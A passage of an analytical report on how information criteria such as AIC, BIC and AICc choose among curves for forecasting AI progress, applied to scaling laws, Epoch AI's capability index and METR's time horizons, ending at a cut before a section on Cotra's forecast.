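The two tests leave different amounts of data along the axis being extended. For the smallest model, the researchers had runs covering a 64-fold range of training lengths, from which they predicted the two longest runs, up to four times longer. Without the largest model, they had only two sizes, 51 and 124 million parameters, from which to predict a third twice as large as the second. Two sizes are too few to reliably separate a floor from an exponent, so the additive formula's success may be partly luck. When the researchers left out the smallest model instead, one of the coupled formulas had the lowest error.

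Everett and Qiu are cautious about their choice of formula. The leading formula beat the runner-up by less than one point on either criterion. When they refitted the candidates to bootstrap samples, drawn from the data with replacement, the ranking varied between samples. They then checked their conclusions about the optimizers under four of the formulas, which is safer than relying on the top-ranked one alone.

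In all five kinds of hold-out test, the predictions extended only two to four times beyond the fitted data. The result is still a clear warning, because applying the same penalty to almost the same 76 numbers led to a good formula for longer training but a bad one for larger models.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

A flexible curve can describe a break only if the data contain signs of it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fitted data included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points up to about 415, so repeating the smaller runs would not have revealed the break.

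The prior-fitted network has the same limitation by design. It was trained on artificial curves, and those that were falling at the cut-off usually had no later breaks, because Lee and colleagues judged unexpected future breaks too difficult to predict. The network, which was the most accurate method in their tests, therefore allows for past breaks but mostly assumes that the latest downward trend will continue.

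### From loss to task scores

Most people who use AI forecasts care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated both loss and task performance for the same language models, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives typical errors for the unified law, with the Chinchilla form's errors in brackets. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

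| Models | Loss | Common-sense questions | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, Hoffmann's runs | 0.4% (1.7%) | – | 1.1% (2.1%) |
| Transformers, constant learning rate | 0.8% (7.2%) | 1.3% (4.5%) | 2.2% (3.1%) |
| Recurrent networks | 0.5% (3.1%) | 1.2% (5.2%) | 1.7% (3.0%) |

The unified law's errors on task scores were 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as its errors on the loss. The Chinchilla form shows no such pattern because it predicted the loss badly when the learning rate was constant. A smooth loss is easier to forecast than task scores only when the forecast uses a suitable curve.

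Task scores can also change abruptly when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%. A forecaster who had only the early scores would see almost no progress to extrapolate.

Small percentage errors on these benchmarks can be misleading for the same reason. The BIG-Bench results use error rates. If a model's error rate falls from 99% to 98%, its success rate doubles, but a forecast of no change would miss the error rate by only 1%.

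In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed a wider set of published data and found that task scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems fairly well, after excluding the 15 hardest. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 answered almost all the questions correctly. A straight line through the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline, and neither AIC nor BIC could have corrected that without data from a larger model.

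## Epoch's capability index: one straight line or two

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can track progress for years. Epoch has published AIC and BIC scores for two trends fitted to the index, and the underlying data, so anyone can recalculate the scores and compare the forecasts with later models.

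### How the index is built

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

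The scale's units are arbitrary, since doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150.

The ECI behaves roughly like a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their conversion, each ECI point corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer, so a straight line on the index is comparable to a log-linear fit. The method doesn't use dates, so it doesn't force the trend to be straight. However, the logistic function sets the scale's spacing, and a different function could add or remove a bend.

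### Seventeen record scores

Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record, from Gopher at 104 to Gemini 3 Pro at 154. It fitted one straight line to these points, then two lines joined at a breakpoint. To place the breakpoint, it tried 5,000 dates spaced about six hours apart and kept the one that gave the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

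The single line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and the two joined lines scored 43.6 and 47.0. The AIC gap of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of exp(5.2/2) = 13.5 in favor of the break. The BIC gap of 3.4 gives a ratio of exp(3.4/2) = 5.5. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7, presumably because it used unrounded scores.

AICc is less favorable to the break. Adding a second line removes 42% of the squared error, which improves the fit term by 9.2. With 17 data points, AICc's extra penalty for the break is 7.6, so the two-line model leads by only 1.6, an evidence ratio of 2.2. Epoch AI's parameter counts of 2 and 4 leave out the noise variance, and using them in AICc would overstate the lead as 2.7.

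Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new sets of 17 points from the original 17, with replacement. The model with a break scored better than the single line on AIC in 90% of these resamples and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages probably overstate the evidence for a break. An average resample contains only about 11 different points, but AIC and BIC are still calculated as if there were 17. Resampling also adds noise of its own, so a useless parameter improves the fit term by about 2 on average, instead of 1.

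In a separate bootstrap, the 90% interval for the later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the 90% interval for the breakpoint was March 2023 to August 2024.

### The price of a searched breakpoint

Epoch AI counted the breakpoint as one parameter, like a slope. But searching thousands of dates for the best breakpoint adds more flexibility than one slope does. It adds far less than thousands of parameters would, because neighbouring dates produce almost the same fit.

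If progress had followed a single line with independent noise, adding a second slope from a date fixed in advance would improve the fit this much about 0.7% of the time. Searching for the best date raises that to about 4%. When a break is counted as two extra parameters, as is usual, AIC would select a false break up to about 30% of the time on these dates, BIC about 15% and AICc about 7%.

Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, propose a penalty that counts each break as three regression coefficients. In their simulations, versions of BIC and the related Hannan–Quinn criterion that use this penalty performed well overall. A later paper on a different type of regression, *Structural break inference using information criteria* (2015), also found that BIC works well when it penalizes a break date more than a coefficient, and that AIC badly overestimates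 the number of breaks.

Counting the break date as three parameters and the new slope as one doubles the extra penalty, to 8 under AIC and 11.3 under BIC. The table uses this count and adds a quadratic, which lets the pace change smoothly without a breakpoint. The AICc column counts the date as one parameter and also counts the noise variance.

| Curve | AIC | BIC | AICc | AIC, date charged as three | BIC, date charged as three |
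|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

With the heavier penalty, one line has a better BIC than two by 2.2, but two lines still have the better AIC, by 1.2. A quadratic scores better than either on both criteria. The heavier penalty therefore weakens the case for a sudden break in April 2024 more than the case for acceleration. It may also be too heavy here, because Hall and colleagues' penalty is for regressions that can jump at a break, whereas Epoch AI required its two lines to meet.

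The criteria also assume independent noise, which is doubtful for a series of records. A surprisingly good model raises the score that every later record must beat, so its effect lasts. Here a squared term removes 24% of the squared error, and the searched break removes 42%. On a 17-point random walk, a squared term removes 37% on average, so neither figure would be unusual if most of the surprises in the index were permanent.

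Ho and colleagues tested a related method on artificial benchmark data. They fitted two joined lines and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold. When there was no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. On real data, the method also found a break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2.

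### Forecasts from two dates

The published scores allow the same comparison as of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nine of the 17 records date from before then. On these nine, two joined lines beat one by 8.2 on AIC and 7.9 on BIC, larger margins than on all 17. BIC would have favored two lines even with the break date counted as three parameters.

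But this break is a slowdown, with the slope falling to 3.1 points a year after April 2022. The next table compares forecasts from the nine points with forecasts from all 17.

| Fitted to | Forecast for | One line | Two joined lines | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 records, to May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 140.3 | 132.8 | 150.0 |
| 9 records, to May 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 142.7 | 133.7 | 154.0 |
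| 17 records, to November 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.7 |
| 17 records, to November 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 162.5 |

In September 2024, following AIC or BIC would have increased the forecast error for GPT-5 from about 10 points to 17. AICc would have kept the single line, because with only nine data points its extra penalty for a break is 19. In late 2025, all three criteria selected the better forecast. BIC with the heavier penalty would have selected the worse one if the quadratic had not been a candidate.

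Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results arrive, so a forecaster in 2024 would not have had exactly these scores. Four of the nine records come from a period of just over three months, and their scores are very uncertain. The 90% interval for one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127. Ho and colleagues used a single line for their own hindcast from September 2024, and say it slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

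Part of the single line's error in 2026 arose because the line was already 3.1 points too low at Gemini 3 Pro, the last record used in the fit. A forecast that starts from that model's actual score and rises by the line's 10.9 points a year gives 160.0 for June 2026, which is 2.5 points too low instead of 5.6.

The December 2025 analysis also contains one doubtful date. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but the index data from September 2026 give the May version 127.2 and a September version 132.7. Correcting this makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record-holder in June 2024, and the improvement from adding the break rises from 9.2 to about 10.4. With the heavier penalty, one line still scores better on BIC than two, but by less than a point.

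### Eight curves on four measures

The December analysis did not compare the break with smoothly accelerating growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the two in April, using eight curves. The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest implied growth, with t in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
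| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 4 |
| Piecewise line | One line or two joined lines, chosen by BIC | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

The study fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The main score was the typical error on all points up to six months after the fitted data ended, a limit Epoch AI chose in advance.

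The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single line did best on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, which may be why training aimed at reasoning helped less there. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

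The same conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, for example by using only major named releases instead of records. But several accelerating curves performed almost as well as the reasoning split. To compare them, Epoch AI left out individual observations, or blocks of them, and kept every curve that then beat the reasoning split in at least 5% of cases. It concluded that progress had sped up, but that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

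The reasoning split has as many coefficients as two joined lines, but its break comes from knowing how developers built each model, not from a search. The split can also represent a sudden jump, which joined lines cannot. When the index jumped with the first reasoning models in September 2024, two joined lines could only approximate the jump by bending earlier. That may explain why the estimated break falls in April, five months before the jump.

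This knowledge was available for only part of the test. The earliest fits end before any reasoning model existed, so they have no data for the second line. The ECI validation period also covers less than two years, so it contains fewer than four separate six-month stretches, although overlapping windows produce many more errors to average.

Six months is also too short to tell the main candidates apart. When fitted to the 17 records, the quadratic and the two joined lines differ by only 0.3 points six months after the last record, while the records scatter around the joined lines by about 2.8 points. On the five records set between December 2025 and June 2026, both curves had a typical error of about 0.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the single line.

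### Forecasts for the end of 2026 and later

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a simpler trend. It fitted one line, with a slope of 14 points a year, to the 13 reasoning models that had set records since September 2024. A second line, with a slope of 6 points a year, was fitted to the ten models that had set records among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for a record-setting model released on that date.

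The next table extends this line and the curves fitted to the 17 earlier records. Its last row adds an October 2025 bend to the reasoning line.

| Curve | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 17 records | 163 | 185 | 206 |
| Two joined lines, 17 records | 172 | 203 | 233 |
| Quadratic, 17 records | 174 | 218 | 272 |
| Reasoning line, September 2026 | 170 | 198 | 227 |
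| Reasoning line with a bend in October 2025 | 172 | 206 | 240 |

Only the single line's forecast for the end of 2026 falls outside the prediction interval. It is almost certainly too low, because Claude Fable 5 already reached 162.5 in June. The other four forecasts are within 4 points of one another, so the outcome will probably not distinguish between them.

The AICc scores of these two curves differ by only 0.3, but by the end of 2030 the quadratic is 39 points above the two joined lines. At 17% per point, that gap means a time horizon nearly 400 times as long, although the conversion may not hold so far beyond the models used to estimate it.

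The prediction interval allows for measurement error, uncertainty in the slope and the scatter of models around the line, but not for another change of slope. A similar interval drawn in early September 2024 around a line through the records up to then would have left out the main source of error, the arrival of a new kind of model.

New records also came unevenly after the last fitted point. No model in the index beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September 2026, while the reasoning line rose by about 3 points. Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the ECI, but that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own work. A correct forecast of the index could therefore still mislead someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular job.

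### A possible further change of pace

Progress may have sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

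The confidence interval does not include the uncertainty from how METR set up the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

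The public index gives weaker evidence of a similar change. Adding a bend on 7 October 2025 to the line through the 13 reasoning records gives slopes of 12.5 points a year before that date and 17.0 after, a ratio of 1.4. If the date is taken from METR's work and isn't counted as a parameter, the bend scores better than the straight line by 2.4 on AIC and 1.8 on BIC, and the two are almost tied on AICc. If the date is counted as one parameter, the bend scores better by 0.4 on AIC, but the straight line scores better by 0.7 on BIC. Only six of the records come after the bend, and including the quiet summer of 2026 would weaken the case for it.

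The cause of the acceleration matters more for the long-range forecast than these small margins. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the slope should keep rising, and a line with one more bend would be too low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

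One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy also depends on the pace of progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The choice of baseline period therefore affects whether the threshold has been met, just as it affects the estimated size of a break. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July.

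Outside forecasters cannot fully check the evidence for the acceleration because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

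## METR's time horizons: curves that fit alike and forecast differently

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. These units make it easier to picture than an index score. Forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete projects that take people months or years.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When a task has no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 rely on such estimates. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

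Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

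METR then fits a log-linear trend to h against release date to find the doubling time. The first step doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just five of those. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

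### A penalty inside the measurement

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that subtracted β² from the quantity being maximized, which flattened every success curve. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

Alexander Barry, a statistician working with METR, then tried pulling each AI's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. He scored the results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The harder he pulled, the more the predictions improved, so the best version gave every AI the same slope. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of 26 AIs, one shared slope also beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

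Using fewer parameters therefore helped predict success on tasks like those already in the suite. It also changes the trend, because the shared slope puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8.3 hours instead of 12. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals about two months of progress.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, compared three curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. In their simplest forms, with t now standing for the date, they are

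linear: h = a + bt

exponential: ln h = a + bt

hyperbolic: 1/h = a − bt

The exponential, the straight line in hours and the hyperbola each have two coefficients, so a simplicity penalty can't affect their ranking. METR reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. That is good evidence against the straight line and this particular hyperbola, but little evidence for or against milder acceleration, which needs a third coefficient.

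METR also rejects an S-shaped logistic curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing and because small changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

### One record, three doubling times

The January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The whole-record figure uses older estimates for models from before 2023. The next table projects each trend forward from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon, as corrected in March, as about five hours.

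| | Whole record | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days | – |
| Growth per year | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 8.9 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours | At least 16 hours |
| METR's update, 20 November 2026 | 18 hours | 34 hours | 84 hours | About a work week |
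| Horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year | July 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 | – |

A simplicity penalty can't be used to choose among these lines, because METR fitted each one to different data. Yet the choice of starting year moves the forecast date for a time horizon of one working year by two and a half years.

The measurements in early 2026 were above all three lines, but they are very imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only the slowest of the three projections for that model falls outside the interval, by half an hour. The starting value for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, although it shares some of that error with the Mythos Preview estimate because both models attempted the same tasks.

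The interval makes it unlikely that horizons had stopped at five hours, but it spans 2.7 doublings, which is too wide to identify the growth rate. The fastest and slowest lines move apart by 2.3 doublings a year, so they take 14 months to separate by the width of the interval.

By November METR had added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them to test newer models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If a work week is 40 hours, the line fitted to data since 2023 came closest. The comparison is rough, because the tasks have changed and the models came out before METR published the results.

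The fastest line, with a doubling time of 89 days, would have done worse if restarted from the latest result, Opus 4.6's 12 hours. It would have predicted about 114 hours for 20 November, nearly three times the measured value.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how the choice looked before the new suite existed. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. A few months later, METR's new tasks and newer models gave 89 days for the period since 2024.

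### AIC and BIC on two versions of the tasks

METR's January announcement lists seven models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5, with estimates from both the old and the new suite, so the penalties can be applied to the same models once with each suite's estimates. The table compares a straight line with a quadratic, both fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, using the values from before the March correction.

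| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in fit from the squared term | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Choice by AIC and BIC (extra penalty about 2) | Quadratic | Quadratic |
| Choice by AICc (extra penalty 14) | Line | Line |
| Line's forecast for 20 November 2026 | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| Quadratic's forecast for 20 November 2026 | 70 hours | 199 hours |

AIC and BIC selected the quadratic over the line on both suites. The outcome was about 40 hours, so the quadratic was the better forecast on the old suite, where it was too high by a factor of 1.7 and the line was too low by a factor of 2.7. It was the worse forecast on the new suite, where it was too high by a factor of 5 and the line was too low by a factor of 1.3. The ranking on each suite is the same if the target date is mid-September.

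Seven models are too few for much confidence, and they leave a gap between November 2023 and February 2025. But the reversal came from changing the tasks, while the models, curves and penalties stayed the same. The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

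### Four trajectories with almost the same score

A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combined METR's two steps. It estimated each task's difficulty and each AI's ability together, with ability following one of four curves over time. It also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which METR's method doesn't model explicitly.

The next table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month or 125 years. In the last column, reaching a horizon means 80% success on a randomly chosen task of that length.

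| Curve for ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years | 125 years, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | December 2030 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | September 2031 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The four curves' leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points. This score is the total log-probability that a fitted model gives to left-out results. AIC doubles the log-likelihood, so the gap is equivalent to about 12 AIC points. That would be large for a regression on 17 data points, but here the score is a sum over thousands of task results, and the reanalysis treats the curves as fitting equally well.

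This kind of validation is also a weak test of a trend. Even with one result left out, an AI's results on all the other tasks largely determine the estimate of its ability, so the curve over time hardly affects the prediction. Validation in time order would be a much stronger test of the curve, but the result would be noisy with so few models.

The linear and quadratic curves give mean forecast dates for a 125-year time horizon that are two and a half years apart. Their 95% intervals overlap: June 2031 to October 2033 for the linear curve and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact.

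The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a specific date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the analyst's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it, and a forecast of the date would essentially repeat the assumption.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the reanalysis had used only the newer data, and that a record going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favor a linear curve or a slightly accelerating power law. The analyst then added the older models, and the scores differed by at most about 3 points. The longer record has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. The reanalysis didn't fit a line with a breakpoint, although Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves favored separate lines for reasoning and other models on METR's data too.

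Barry disputed a different result from the reanalysis, that frontier models had an 80% horizon of only about six minutes. METR's figure for the same model was 42 minutes, and Barry's Bayesian version gave roughly double METR's figures for recent models. He suspected that the reanalysis had mixed scatter from real differences in difficulty with scatter from errors in guessed task lengths. The disagreement affects the level of the horizons much more than their growth rate, and by the reanalysis's estimate it shifts forecast dates by no more than about a year.

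### Hours as a measure of difficulty

All these curves rest on the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs, which predicted held-out results better. The flexible curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

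This could explain part of the apparent acceleration. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Frontier models thus crossed the easy stretch during 2024, so a line fitted from that year would be too steep.

The flat region can't explain all of the difference. OpenAI's o3 was already past it in April 2025, with a horizon of two hours. Growth from there to 40 hours by November 2026 implies a doubling time of about 135 days, well below 196 days. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

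Errors in the human times affect the estimated doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would move the date of reaching any given horizon about five months earlier or later.

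One untested bias is that METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time would also be wrong.

### Is there a ceiling?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point, where it starts to slow. Its purpose was to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer the S-curve as a rigorous forecast.

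A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so if the curve describes the horizon in hours and the inflection has passed, the horizon can never double again. Frontier models were at about five hours in late 2025, so an inflection before then would put the ceiling below ten hours. Opus 4.6 later measured about 12 hours, though the lower bound of its interval was 5.3, and the work-week result in November makes an inflection before 2026 very hard to defend.

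Horizons could still level off later, and the saturating curve in the Bayesian reanalysis fitted about as well as the others. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace, probably in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Developers could scale this training up quickly while it used a small share of their computing budgets, but not once it used a large share.

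Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for November 2026, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. Damped trends did well in forecasting competitions, but here a damped trend would have started slowing too early.

### Why horizons might have to accelerate

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that horizons must eventually grow superexponentially. If AI one day matches human experts on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so growth must at some point outpace any fixed doubling time. Each doubling of task length may also require fewer new abilities than the last. Someone who can run a project for a year probably needs to learn little more to run one for two years, whereas going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may involve planning and correcting mistakes for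 the first time.

In the simplest version, the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes a fraction r less than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] / r

As n grows, this approaches T/r, so the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. The table starts from a horizon of five hours in November 2025, assuming T = 131 days and a working year of 2,000 hours.

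| Shortening per doubling | 1 working year | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 2028 | June 2031 | Never |
| 5% | June 2028 | November 2029 | January 2033 |
| 10% | January 2028 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 15% | September 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 |

The AI Futures Model, the project's later forecasting model, uses this idea to estimate when AI will be able to take over programming from people. The Bayesian reanalysis uses a 125-year threshold because of this model. Changing the shortening from zero to 10% moves the forecast date for that threshold more than two and a half years earlier, although the two curves reach a horizon of one working year only 11 months apart.

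Kwa objects that the forecast depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten, and that there is little data on this. METR's new suite covers about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the doubling time would fall by about a quarter over that span. Changing the task suite reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 20%, so revising the tasks could produce or hide an effect of this size.

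The argument from an infinite horizon also doesn't establish when growth would accelerate. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach decades of work, and only then accelerate. Even without acceleration, a doubling time of 131 days would bring the horizon to 125 working years in 2031, and few tasks longer than that exist to test whether growth is exponential or faster.

Long tasks may also be harder to learn. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Many months-long projects fit that description, so each doubling could become harder instead of easier.

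Kwa has built a simpler model with eight parameters, based on the AI Futures Model. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, it predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. No outcome is available yet to test whether the simpler model forecasts better.

An earlier superexponential forecast, the *AI 2027* curve for 80% horizons, has been tested. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read the curve as predicting about four hours for the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, so the curve was too high by a factor of almost six. This is evidence against that curve's rate of acceleration, but slower acceleration remains possible.

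### What a horizon leaves out

As with Epoch AI's index, a correct forecast of time horizons may still overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* curve, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which would mean that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's.

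METR's November tests support the same conclusion. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already warned that a time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, since some are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

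### Cotra's forecast for 2026

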